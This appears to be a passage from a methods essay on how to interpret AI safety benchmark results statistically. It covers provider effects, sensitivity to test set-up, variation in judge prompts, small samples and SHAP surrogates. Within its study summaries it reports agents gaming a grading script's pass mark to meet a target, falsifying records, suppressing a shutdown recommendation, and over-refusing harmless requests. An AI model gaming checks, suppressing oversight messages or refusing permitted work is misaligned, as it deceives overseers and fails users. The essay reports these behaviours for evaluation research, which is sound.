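In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models from eight providers to write social media posts based on claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed outlets. A model's integrity score is the share of its responses that neither repeat the claim at full strength nor make it more harmful. Scores ranged from 9.3% for Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

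According to the paper, model size doesn't predict safety among models from the same provider. The clearest evidence is from Mistral, whose models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 12%, 11% and 9%. Anthropic's three models scored between 87% and 91%, but their sizes aren't public, so these scores show only that different products from one company behave alike. The comparison is descriptive, and the range from 3 to 14 billion parameters is too narrow to rule out an effect at other sizes.

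The evidence that the provider matters is much stronger. Among the 14 models from providers with more than one model in the test, provider accounts for about 98% of the variance in scores (random groups would account for about 31%). A SHAP bar chart would show one very long bar for provider, but the list of scores already makes that effect obvious. The chart's result for size would be unreliable because so many parameter counts are missing.

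Differences between providers can also come from outside the model. When Quelle and colleagues tested factual claims critical of China, the company Moonshot blocked 55 of 200 prompts before its model, Kimi K3, could answer. An evaluator who recorded only the final responses would mistake the filter's effect for a result of training.

Some of the high integrity scores reflect general caution. Claude Haiku 4.5 fully complied with only 70% of requests to post harmless political facts, compared with 95 to 97% for the Mistral models. The gap between compliance with harmless and harmful requests is 56 to 62 points for Anthropic's models, 43 to 51 for the current OpenAI models and 5 to 8 for the Mistral models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are much closer on this measure than on integrity. A surrogate model fitted to integrity scores alone would not distinguish caution from good judgement.

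### When scale helps one family and harms another

Size may also interact with family, so that larger models are safer in one family and less safe in another. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) found a possible example in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They gave 12 models 40 office-style tasks in which the easiest way to hit a performance target was to break a rule, for instance by falsifying patient records. Each task had two versions, one that demanded the result and one that only encouraged it.

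| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Became unsafe | Became safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 28.8% (20 billion) | 36.2% (120 billion) | 10 of 80 runs | 4 of 80 runs |
| Qwen3.6 | 43.8% (27 billion) | 28.8% (Max-Preview) | 1 of 80 runs | 13 of 80 runs |

The percentages are rates of serious violations. The larger model's rate was 7.5 percentage points higher than the smaller model's in gpt-oss and 15 points lower in Qwen3.6, an interaction of 22.5 points. Averaged over the two families, the larger models look slightly safer, which would mislead someone choosing between the gpt-oss models.

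Li and colleagues explain the difference with examples. In one task, an agent had to grade students under a fixed policy and reach a pass rate of 85%. The smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading script and accepted the true rate of 71%. The larger one read the script, found the pass mark setting, and tried other values until every student passed. In a medical task, the smaller Qwen model left out an abdominal scan to stay within the budget, while the larger one ordered the scan and reported that it had missed the cost target. Li and colleagues suggest that greater ability can help a model find loopholes or recognise why it shouldn't use them.

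The paper gives no interval for either size comparison, but the counts allow a rough test. Treating the 80 runs in each family as independent gives p = 0.18 for the 10-to-4 split in gpt-oss, so the harm there could easily be chance. The 1-to-13 split in Qwen has p = 0.002. The difference between the two splits is also hard to explain by chance (p ≈ 0.001), so the interaction is better supported than the claim that scale made gpt-oss worse. However, all these p-values are somewhat too small because the two versions of each task are related.

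The larger problem is that the evidence comes from only two pairs of models. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview is a proprietary model of undisclosed size, and its developer may have trained it differently from the 27-billion-parameter version. SHAP interaction values computed from a table of 12 models would not solve this problem. Li and colleagues were right to compare models directly on the same tasks, and the next step would be to test more sizes within each family.

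### What a family name can predict

Model families may also differ in how they trade off complying with harmful requests against refusing harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no correlation between these two kinds of error across 21 models (−0.03), though with so few models the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. The study of robotic attendants found a similarly weak rank correlation across 72 models (−0.10). But the correlation was −0.89 within the seven Claude models and −0.82 within the seven Gemini models, so in those two families, models with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless commands. This pattern is hidden in a plot of all 72 models because the families have different baseline error rates.

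A model family's past violation rate does not reliably predict the rate of its next release. Li and colleagues compared nine pairs of older and newer models on the same tasks, and the violation rate rose in four pairs and fell in five. It rose from 6% in GPT-5.1 to 21% in GPT-5.5, and from 40% in Grok 4.1 to 63% in Grok 4.20. The 95% intervals for both increases exclude zero. A surrogate that used model family as a feature and was fitted to GPT-5.1's results would have underestimated the rate for GPT-5.5.

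*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) tests how well a provider's record predicts the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed against a model. One baseline is the average for the provider's other models. The paper's own method gives the new model a few attack prompts, then combines the attacks' success rate with a prediction based on how the model's responses compare with those of models already tested. With five prompts, this method predicted the full result better than the provider's average did under both scoring methods tested.

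## How much of a safety score comes from the test set-up?

A safety score depends partly on how the evaluator ran the test. The evaluator chooses a prompt template, the number of worked examples, a decoding method (always taking the most probable next word, or drawing words at random with a given temperature) and a scoring rule. Often a second language model, called the judge, decides whether each answer is harmful. If the evaluation table has no columns for these choices, their effects will appear as noise or be wrongly attributed to a model feature.

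Suppose a lenient judge scored all the large models in the balanced table of 40 invented models and reported rates 0.10 too low. Large models then average 0.30 instead of 0.40, so the gap between small and large models grows from 0.15 to 0.25. A surrogate without a judge column attributes the whole gap to size. Adding the column doesn't help, because it is identical to the size column. If the lenient judge had instead scored half the models in each size group, the gap would still be 0.15, and a judge column would account for the extra scatter.

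### Settings that nobody recorded

Li and colleagues found an unrecorded setting in their own software while preparing *SafetyRepro*. When a prompt was too long, an early version cut off the end, which contained the question. Fixing this and seven other bugs changed individual scores by up to 51 percentage points. The average score rose by 3.5 points for Yi-1.5-9B and fell by 0.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.0 for Mistral-7B. Anyone who had analysed the earlier scores would have mistaken the effects of these bugs for properties of the models.

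Recording the main settings may not be enough either. The same team ran Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA with three popular testing packages and got scores of 46.0%, 61.7% and 67.7%, even though each run used the same decoding, no worked examples and 300 questions. Each package drew its own questions, and they differed in which probabilities they compared, such as those of full answers or of the letters A to D. A table that combines results from several packages therefore needs a column for the software and its version.

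A test setting can also favor some models over others. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 26 small language models, including one trained to reason aloud before it answers. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, their software read only the first token of each answer. The reasoning model often began with a word such as "Okay" instead of an answer letter, so its accuracy was close to zero. If the results table had no column for answer format, reasoning training would seem to make models extremely biased.

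### Three models and 612 test results

*SafetyRepro* measures how much ordinary choices of test set-up can change a comparison between models. Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B with four prompt templates, three decoding methods, two scoring rules and zero, three or five worked examples. In free-form scoring, the model writes an answer and software extracts its choice. In probability scoring, software compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. Four of the five benchmarks have 48 valid set-ups each. The fifth, CrowS-Pairs, allows only probability scoring and has 12.

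| Benchmark | Orderings of the models (of 6) | Set-ups that reverse the usual winner | Variance due to model | Variance due to settings | Variance due to interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 5 | 23 of 48 | 25% | 19% | 41% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 4 | 21 of 48 | 9% | 35% | 45% |
| ToxiGen (implicit hate speech) | 5 | 17 of 48 | 2% | 27% | 48% |
| XSTest (exaggerated refusal) | 6 | 14 of 48 | 9% | 22% | 54% |
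| CrowS-Pairs (social bias) | 3 | 3 of 12 | – | – | – |

The third column is for the pair of models with the most reversals. On TruthfulQA, for example, one model did better in nearly half of the set-ups and the other did better in the rest. On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing the set-up, though one of those rankings occurs only at a sampling temperature of 0.7, the highest in the study.

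On TruthfulQA, the ranking of Yi, Mistral and Qwen changes with the test set-up. When the models choose the most probable words, are given no worked examples and are scored on free-form answers, a minimal template puts Yi first, Mistral second and Qwen last, each at least 15 percentage points ahead of the next. A more detailed template puts Qwen first, just ahead of Yi, and Mistral last. Probability scoring puts Mistral first and Yi last with either template. A developer could defend any of these set-ups as normal practice.

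Pass marks are just as fragile. If the limit on TruthfulQA were 50%, Mistral would pass in exactly half of the 48 set-ups.

Some of the other reversals may be noise. A lead of one question counts the same as a lead of 50, and each benchmark has only about 295 questions. At a score of 80%, the standard error is about 2.3 points, so two models that differ by 3 points could easily swap places on another set of questions. Li and colleagues reran four TruthfulQA set-ups on three random subsets of the questions and found the same rankings apart from one tie. But the subsets overlapped heavily, because each contained 80% of the questions, and the researchers didn't repeat the check on XSTest. I trust the claim that rankings can reverse more than the exact number of rankings.

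A few set-ups may also have stopped the test from working. All three models have the same lowest score, 50.5%, on both ToxiGen and XSTest, which is about what guessing between two answers would give. On these benchmarks, the template for step-by-step reasoning produced more answers that the software couldn't read. Dropping the set-ups where more than 5% of any model's answers were unreadable left 39 set-ups for XSTest, and all six rankings of the models still occurred.

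### Settings and interactions

The variance shares in the table were calculated from the free-form scores alone. The settings (template, decoding and number of examples) account for more variance than the choice of model on three of the four benchmarks. This result depends heavily on which models are compared. The three models here are similar in size, and their average ToxiGen scores are within about 5 points of each other, so the choice of model could account for little of the variance. It would account for a larger share if the set included much safer and much less safe models. The ratio also depends on the statistical method. On XSTest, settings account for 2.4 times as much variance as the choice of model, but another standard calculation gives a ratio of 1.3.

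For ranking models, interactions matter more than the settings' separate effects. A template that lowers every model's score by 10 points can't change the ranking if every model is tested with it. It distorts the ranking only when models are tested with different templates, as on a leaderboard that collects published scores. But an interaction between model and template can change the ranking even when every model is given the same test. Interactions account for 41 to 54% of the variance, though this figure also includes interactions between two settings, such as template and decoding, which shift all the models' scores together.

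The size of a model may affect how much the settings matter. Li and colleagues repeated four set-ups with larger versions of Qwen and Yi. On XSTest, the gap between the best and worst set-up shrank from 35 to 7 points for Qwen and from 14 to 2 for Yi. On TruthfulQA, it grew from 49 to 63 points for Qwen and from 22 to 28 for Yi. So larger models aren't always less sensitive to the set-up, and the effect of size on a score can also depend on which set-up is used.

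### Counting first, then SHAP

Li and colleagues counted the reversals directly, and used boosted trees (from LightGBM) and SHAP only to find the settings responsible for them. One surrogate predicted the score from the model, the benchmark and the settings. Others used only the settings to predict which of two models would score higher.

With this order of work, a surrogate that fits badly can do little damage. The analyst may blame the wrong setting, but the reversals are still in the data.

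If the scoring rule has a long bar in the SHAP results, the analyst can also check its effect directly by comparing pairs of tests in the grid that differ only in that rule. In these pairs, the rule changed Qwen's TruthfulQA score by up to 47 points. Such comparisons are better evidence than the surrogate, which is useful for finding them quickly among hundreds of results.

A factor that never varies across tests gets a SHAP value of zero, even if it affects scores. All 612 tests used models compressed to 4 bits per parameter, so compression's value was zero. In 54 paired tests without this compression, scores typically changed by 1.7 points, but one of Yi's scores on XSTest fell by 21 points. The low SHAP values for instruction tuning in the multilingual study had a similar cause.

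### The wording of the judge's instructions

The judge that grades a model's answers is another source of variation. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench test and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge each answer with 12 different prompts. The prompts asked for either a claim-by-claim check or an overall verdict, with or without an expert persona for the judge. Each of the four combinations had three wordings, and all 12 prompts used the same definition of harm.

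Across versions of the judge's prompt, the measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but only from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1. Rewording the prompt mattered more than changing its structure or persona, and moved DeepSeek's rate by up to 20 points when both were held fixed. Overall verdicts gave an average rate of 13.6%, compared with 10.7% for claim-by-claim checks, and the persona made a difference of only 1.5 points. A column that records "overall verdict, no persona" would therefore miss most of the variation, so evaluators need to keep the full text of the judge's prompt.

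Rankings changed only between models with similar harmful rates. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one prompt (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower one with another (15.0% against 16.8%). DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate with every prompt. Claude judged its own answers here, which could affect its ranking.

Most of the disagreement was about copyright. The harmful rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, and no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so it could account for about 10 of the 12 points of variation in the six models' average rate. An evaluator who cares mainly about weapons or cybercrime could report those categories separately and avoid much of the problem. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt is most accurate.

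Zhang also ran a version with three judge models, but gave each judge different prompts. The last column of this table is an average over the six models, using only Zhang's results for Claude.

| Judge prompts | Judge in the mixed version | Harmful rate | Claude's rate with the same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, wordings 1 and 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| Overall verdict, wordings 1 and 2 | MiniMax M2 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
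| Wording 3 of every type | GLM-5 | 14.2% | 17.0% |

When all the judges use the same prompts, Claude reports higher rates than either of the others. In the third column, GLM-5 looks by far the strictest and Claude the most lenient, but Claude looks lenient only because it received the prompts that produce the lowest rates. This would be obvious from a grid in which every judge used every prompt, but it could not be reliably detected with a surrogate fitted only to the mixed version.

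### What to do with answers that are neither safe nor harmful

Many safety tests give 1 for a safe answer, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for anything in between. Under this rule, a model that writes nonsense in reply to every request scores 0.5. A fluent model that refuses 40% of harmful requests and carries out the rest scores 0.4, so the nonsense model ranks as safer.

Shaik and colleagues found that safety rankings of small models can depend heavily on how ambiguous answers are counted. On HarmBench, GPT-4o as judge gave the middle, ambiguous score to 55% of the answers from 16 models. The team recalculated the ranking with these answers counted as harmful, as safe, as 0.25 or 0.75, or left out. On average, a model's best and worst positions were 7.4 places apart. On Simple Safety Tests, whose requests are short and obviously unsafe, only 6% of answers were ambiguous and the average difference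 was less than one place.

In an analysis of model features, the ability to write a clear answer can easily be mistaken for safety. Across all 26 models, instruction tuning had a correlation of −0.49 with the share of ambiguous answers and a weaker one, 0.36, with the average safety score. This suggests that tuning raises the score partly by making answers easier to classify. The evidence is modest, since Shaik and colleagues examined 13 features and the correlation of −0.49 would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests. Still, analysing the harmful, safe and ambiguous shares as three separate outcomes takes little extra work, and it helps distinguish a feature that moves answers from ambiguous to safe from one that moves them from harmful to safe.

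### Explaining performance from parts of a prompt

Analysts can also treat parts of the prompt as features. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) asked two models to complete "3+2=". They put any subset of ten solved sums, five of them wrong, before the question, along with one of seven instructions or none. They ran all 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 possible prompts. The outcome was the probability that the model assigned to "5".

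A linear regression without interactions accounted for 72% of the variance for Mistral-7B and 76% for GPT-OSS-20B. Wrong sums lowered the probability of the right answer most consistently. Including "2+2=3", for instance, lowered Mistral's by about 22 percentage points on average. Instructions had erratic effects. "Pretend you're a math expert" raised Mistral's probability by about 2 points but lowered GPT-OSS's by about 67.

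Lauziere and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which had correlations of 0.97 and nearly 1 with the regression coefficients. The two measures should agree closely in any complete grid, although the paper presents their agreement as support for the regression. In a complete grid, a coefficient is the average change from adding a component, taken over all combinations of the others. A Shapley value is a similar average with different weights, so agreement between the two doesn't show that the components' effects are additive.

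For the bare question, with no examples or instruction, the regression without interactions predicts a probability of about 61% for Mistral and 73% for GPT-OSS, but the measured values are 38% and 22%. Adding interactions among the examples raised the explained variance to about 85% and 80%. Many of these interactions involved two wrong sums, and most of those were positive, so a second wrong sum usually did less harm than its separate effect would suggest. The regressions didn't include interactions between instructions and examples, which may account for some of the remaining variance.

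*PHRBench* used existing questions instead of a planned grid, and its prompt features overlap much more. Its top-ranked feature, total prompt length (20.75% of the SHAP contribution), is the sum of the lengths of the question, the false statement and the answer options. The surrogate also had a column for each of these lengths, and those three columns received another 21%, so length's combined share could be as high as 42%. Length may also be a proxy for something else, such as the question's subject or format. The paper warns against reading its SHAP values as causal effects, and the analysis gives no evidence that adding filler to a prompt would change how often models correct a false statement.

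*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* covers both models and prompts. It replaced human graders of 631 student answers with 15 language models and measured how well the graders still agreed. Temperature is one of the surrogate's features, but it can't receive any credit because it was 0.8 in every run. The number of output tokens, another feature, depends partly on the model and prompt, so any credit it gets may belong to them. The design also links models with tasks, because some models graded answers to only one of the eight tasks.

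The study's main result also depends on choosing the right set-up. For 91 of 103 grading criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace a human without lowering agreement. Across all the combinations tested, this happened only about 15% of the time. Someone who picks a model and prompt without first comparing them to human grades should expect a success rate closer to 15%.

### What a full grid can separate

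A full factorial grid tests every model with every combination of settings. Each template then appears equally often with each model, decoding method and number of examples, so the settings are uncorrelated with each other and with the models. This removes most of the problems that correlated features cause. The raw average for each template equals its partial dependence (if the surrogate fits the grid exactly), the marginal and conditional rules for Shapley values give the same values for the settings, and the surrogate never has to predict results for an untested combination.

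The grid of tests in *SafetyRepro* is almost complete, but it doesn't combine probability scoring with random sampling, because probability scoring doesn't use any text that the model writes. Half of the tests without sampling therefore use probability scoring, while none of the tests with sampling do. If probability scoring lowered scores by 20 points and decoding had no effect, the tests without sampling would still average 10 points less than those with it. The marginal rule would also require the surrogate to predict a score for probability scoring with sampling, a test that can't exist. Li and colleagues avoided the problem in their analysis of variance by using only the free-form scores, for which the grid is complete.

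Testing every model on the same grid of settings cannot reduce the correlations between features of the models themselves. Suppose an evaluator tests each of the 40 models in the lopsided table with two templates. The table now has 80 rows, and template is uncorrelated with the other features. But each model's size and tuning now appear in two rows instead of one, so the correlation between size and tuning is still 0.8. Ten templates would give 400 rows and the same correlation.

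The 612 results in *SafetyRepro* likewise describe only three models. Qwen, Mistral and Yi differ in developer, training data, tuning and size. Almost any two numerical features can exactly reproduce the average differences between three models, so a surrogate could attribute those differences to size and the share of code in the training data, or equally well to release date and the amount of training text. Li and colleagues sensibly used the model's name as a single feature and didn't try to separate the effects of these features. An evaluator who wanted to separate them would need models that combine the features in different ways, because changing the test settings doesn't change the models' features.

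## How much can a few dozen models show?

Many evaluation tables cover only a few dozen models, so a single model can change the result. In the lopsided table, the partial dependence estimate of the effect of size is −0.15. If one of the two large untuned models had scored 0.90 instead of 0.70, that group would average 0.80, the curve for large models would end at 0.45 instead of 0.40, and the estimated effect would shrink to −0.10.

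Suppose scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the surrogate learns each group's average. The standard error of the size effect is then about 0.03 in the balanced table and 0.05 in the lopsided one. In the lopsided table, the 95% interval for the effect runs from about −0.25 to −0.05. A balanced table would give the same precision with only 14 or 15 models.

Adding features makes strong chance correlations more likely. Suppose an analyst records 20 features that are unrelated to harmful compliance and to each other. The strongest correlation between any of these features and the outcome will typically be about 0.34 in a table of 40 models, and about 0.79 in a table of seven. A flexible surrogate will use such a feature, and SHAP will then attribute part of the prediction to it.

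### Models from the same developer

Because models from one developer tend to be alike, a fifth model from the same company adds less information than a first model from a new one. If 40 models come from eight developers with five models each, and the scores of two models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of an average is three times as large as it would be for independent models:

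1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3

The table then contains about as much information as 13 independent models for estimating the overall average or the effect of a feature that a developer gives all its models, such as a method of safety tuning. The shared background helps when estimating the effect of a feature that varies among a developer's models, such as size, because comparing those models with each other removes the background's influence.

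### A trade-off that disappeared

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its specificity is the share of harmless records that the model labels correctly. Another, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task the model completes. Among the first seven models, those that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other, but this pattern didn't survive the addition of more models. Other correlations in the study also changed as the sample grew:

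| Measures compared | Smaller sample | Larger sample |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18 models) |
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | +0.85 (9 models) | +0.16 (20 models) |
| General knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| General knowledge and resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

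Chance could easily have produced the early trade-off. If two measures are unrelated, their rank correlation across seven models will be at least 0.64, positive or negative, about 14% of the time. When the team drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had correlations of 0.5 or more in absolute value.

The new estimate isn't stable either. Leaving out one developer at a time gave values from −0.22 to +0.39. Even if all 18 models were independent, a 95% interval around +0.02 would run from roughly −0.45 to +0.48. That excludes a trade-off as strong as the early one but not a moderate one.

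Chance is a less convincing explanation for the drop from 0.85 to 0.16, because two unrelated measures would correlate at 0.85 across nine models less than 1% of the time. The first nine models may have differed systematically from the later ones, which standard errors don't account for. The changes in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance.

Small samples also make it hard to interpret a non-significant result. With 18 models, a true correlation has to be about 0.62 for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Wang, Han and colleagues found no significant link between the safety scores and success at ordinary tasks after adjusting for general knowledge. But their interval for AgentHarm ran from −0.79 to +0.23, so they rightly don't conclude that safety and task success are unrelated.

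### Testing the surrogate before explaining it

An analyst should first check that the surrogate predicts held-out models better than a simple guess does, because there is little point in explaining a surrogate that doesn't. A low average error can still hide large errors in the rows that matter most. If a surrogate is exactly right about 36 models in the lopsided table and off by 0.30 for the four large untuned and small tuned ones, its average error is only 0.03, compared with 0.25 for always guessing the mean. But predictions for those two rare groups carry half the weight in the partial dependence curve for size, so the analyst should also check the error in each of them.

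The choice of held-out rows matters too. With random five-fold cross-validation and five models per developer, each held-out model has about three others from its developer in the training data. If any column reveals the developer, a tree can predict the held-out model's score from theirs. Suppose developers' averages have a standard deviation of 0.15, models from one developer vary around that average by 0.05, and no feature has any effect. The typical error will be about 0.06 with random folds and about 0.17 if the analyst holds out all of a developer's models together. The higher error is the correct measure of how the surrogate would do on a new developer, since it has learned nothing that applies there.

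Liu and colleagues used nested cross-validation, which keeps a model's own score out of its prediction but doesn't keep out scores from other models in the same family unless each family is assigned to a single fold. Random folds are reasonable if the goal is to predict the next model from a developer already in the table. To claim that a feature matters for language models in general, the analyst needs to hold out whole families.

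### Resampling by developer

The usual bootstrap treats siblings as independent. A version that respects families works as follows:

1. Draw developers at random with replacement, as many as the table contains.
2. Include all the models of each developer drawn, and include them twice if the developer comes up twice.
3. Refit the surrogate and recompute the curve or the SHAP ranking.
4. Repeat many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

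Wang, Han and colleagues used this kind of resampling for their strongest result, a correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm safety and resistance to jailbreaks, adjusted for general knowledge. A standard formula that treats the 19 models as independent gives an interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Resampling the eight developers widened it to between 0.17 and 0.97. The wider interval would have included zero if two further models, which had no valid AgentHarm score, had both scored 0.90 for safety. Both tests measure harmful compliance, so a positive correlation is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

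This method needs a reasonable number of developers. If both large untuned models in the lopsided table come from one of eight developers, about a third of the resamples will leave that developer out, and the surrogate will have to extrapolate to large untuned models. Leaving out one developer at a time takes only eight refits and makes the dependence on that developer obvious.

### Several surrogates that fit equally well

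Surrogates with the same accuracy can give different explanations. *Performance is not enough* (2023) constructs a data set on which a linear model, a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network all explain 72.9% of the variance in the test data. Their partial dependence curves differ clearly, and the tree uses only one of the three features. The confidence bands around the curves hardly overlap, so the band for one surrogate does not indicate where another surrogate's curve would lie.

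An analyst can fit several types of surrogate with different random seeds, keep those whose held-out error is close to the best, and compare their explanations. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, tested this idea on simulated data with known true effects. For each data set, they measured how closely equally accurate models agreed on the SHAP ranking of the features. This agreement correlated at 0.79 with how well the rankings matched the true one. For agreement between the models' predictions, the correlation was only 0.09.

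Agreement was much less predictive of whether SHAP got the *direction* of an effect right (0.33). Averaging the SHAP values of ten good models made the direction somewhat more accurate, but serious errors remained in some data sets.

The same approach works for response curves. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) averages the partial dependence curves of all models that perform within a set tolerance of the best one, and finds that the number of such models varies widely between data sets. For a small table, the tolerance should be wide because the held-out errors are uncertain.

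Agreement between surrogates rules out only problems caused by the choice of surrogate, because all the surrogates learn from the same rows. If one large untuned model happened to score 0.90, every surrogate that fitted the four group averages would put the effect of size at −0.10. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) treats consistent curves as strong evidence that an effect belongs to the underlying phenomenon, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from a few dozen models, although disagreement between surrogates is still a clear warning.

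### SHAP values for held-out rows

A surrogate can memorise quirks of its training rows, and SHAP values for those rows will then partly reflect those quirks. Banerjee and Raichura avoided this in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of 9,191 attempts by six agents to fix software problems. They described each attempt with 12 features, such as its number of steps and share of errors, and split the attempts into five parts. They fitted boosted trees to four parts, computed SHAP values for the fifth, and repeated this until every attempt had SHAP values from a surrogate that wasn't fitted to it.

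The surrogate was only moderately accurate. Given one successful and one failed attempt, it assigned the successful one a higher chance of success 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Banerjee and Raichura then measured how similar the SHAP values were across each agent's attempts. Average similarity was between 0.77 and 0.83 for the three proprietary agents and between 0.07 and 0.09 for the three based on Llama. When they compared the standardised features directly, all six agents fell between 0.28 and 0.54, with no clear gap between the two groups. The large gap in SHAP similarity therefore depends on how the surrogate weighted the features. They didn't test whether another type of surrogate would produce the same gap.

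The training data for each held-out part of the attempts still included other attempts by the same agents, so the surrogate may have learned to recognise agents, as Banerjee and Raichura acknowledge. Holding out one agent at a time would have taken only six fits. Even with thousands of rows, we can learn little about proprietary and open agents in general from three of each. If we split six agents at random into two groups of three, every agent in one group would outscore every agent in the other in one case out of ten. The three Llama agents also ran on the same agent software, which could explain the gap between proprietary and open agents.

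### Noise in the scores

Each model's score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. A harmful-compliance rate of 0.70 based on 100 requests has a standard error of about 0.05. An analyst can account for this noise by redrawing each model's score using its standard error, refitting the surrogate and seeing how much the explanation changes. Models tested on more questions should also get more weight in the fit.

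Noise from the choice of questions was a minor problem for Wang, Han and colleagues. On their jailbreak test, a model's score had a typical standard error of 2.3 points, while the standard deviation between models was 28.5. Across the five measures they checked, this noise made up at most about 6% of the variance between models. More questions would have helped very little, because the study had too few models. The calculation doesn't cover variation between runs, though, because they ran each model only once on each test.

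Noise matters more when models have similar scores, and its size depends on what the score should represent. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work by NIST, the US standards institute, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population have a larger margin of error, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on that population. An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about harmful requests beyond the test needs the larger margin.

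Averaging over more questions doesn't remove a language-model judge's systematic errors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a package called evalstats, warns against running statistics directly on a judge's raw scores. The package can correct confidence intervals with prediction-powered inference, which uses a smaller set of trusted labels to estimate and remove the judge's error.

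### The comparisons in a page of plots

Ten features give ten response curves and 45 surfaces for pairs. If the analyst tests each of these at the 5% level and none of the features matters, about three will still look significant. The analyst may also have tried several outcomes, scales and surrogates before choosing what to show. In the benchmark audit, the adjusted correlation between R-Judge and avoiding blackmail or leaks changed with the R-Judge measure used, even across the same 18 models. It was +0.41 with specificity, +0.19 with balanced accuracy and −0.46 with the share of unsafe records that the model caught.

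The number of tests grows quickly in larger studies. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of test scenarios and recorded how often 23 models did something unsanctioned, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting the AI down. One of their plots summarises 253 regressions, one for each model in each of 11 scenarios. For each feature, it counts the regressions with at least one significant difference between two of the feature's values. The researchers did not correct for the number of values, and they point out that features with more values will have higher counts.

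A feature with eight values, such as the date in the scenario, has 28 pairs to compare. With ordinary 95% intervals and enough data in each regression, about half the regressions would show at least one significant difference between pairs even if the date had no effect. For a feature with two values, 5% would. The evidence on direction is harder to explain by chance. Giving the AI a goal, or creating a conflict between its goals and those of humans, increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of the cases where it had a large effect.

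The simplest protection is to name a few comparisons in advance and treat the rest as ideas for the next study. If many models remain untested, the analyst can also explore models from one set of developers and check the findings on models from another.

### Additive and mixed-effects models

A simpler surrogate often suits a small table better. An additive model needs fewer rows to estimate its effects, and the analyst can read them directly, without SHAP. It misses interactions, as the surrogate with one split per tree did, but the analyst can add one or two that seem likely in advance, such as the interaction between size and tuning. Adding every pair isn't feasible, because a regression with ten features and all their pairs has 56 coefficients, and the table has only 40 models.

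A mixed-effects regression also includes a baseline for each developer:

log-odds of compliance = b₀ + b₁ × size + b₂ × tuning + b₃ × size × tuning + developer baseline

It assumes that the baselines come from a common distribution. This leads to partial pooling, which pulls each developer's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls harder when there is less data. In a simple case without other features, the estimate is:

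overall average + w × (developer's average − overall average), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation between developers, σ is the standard deviation between models from one developer, and n is the number of models from that developer. Suppose τ and σ are both 0.15 and the overall rate is 0.40. A developer whose only model has a rate of 0.70 gets an estimate of 0.55, while one with ten models that average 0.70 gets 0.67.

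For a table of 40 models and a few features chosen in advance, this regression will usually work better than boosted trees with SHAP. It accounts for families and gives each effect an uncertainty interval. But it needs enough families to estimate how much they vary, and four were too few in the study of robotic health attendants.

Mixed models can also use individual answers instead of average scores. NIST applied them to 22 language models and three benchmarks, and separated differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about data tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, they answered a given question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. The estimates were more precise than simple averages but required extra assumptions.

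### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A Bayesian version adds a prior, which describes the values considered plausible before the data come in. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's framework for such models. It is designed for nested data, such as repeated attempts at tasks within benchmarks, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

One example covers 165 agent tasks, with about ten attempts per task and model. Most tasks had success rates near 0 or 1, so repeated attempts at the same task were far from independent. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate predicted the data better than one that didn't. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) also found that this kind of model worked best, with tasks nested within benchmarks. Adding a level for the domain made the fit slightly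 worse.

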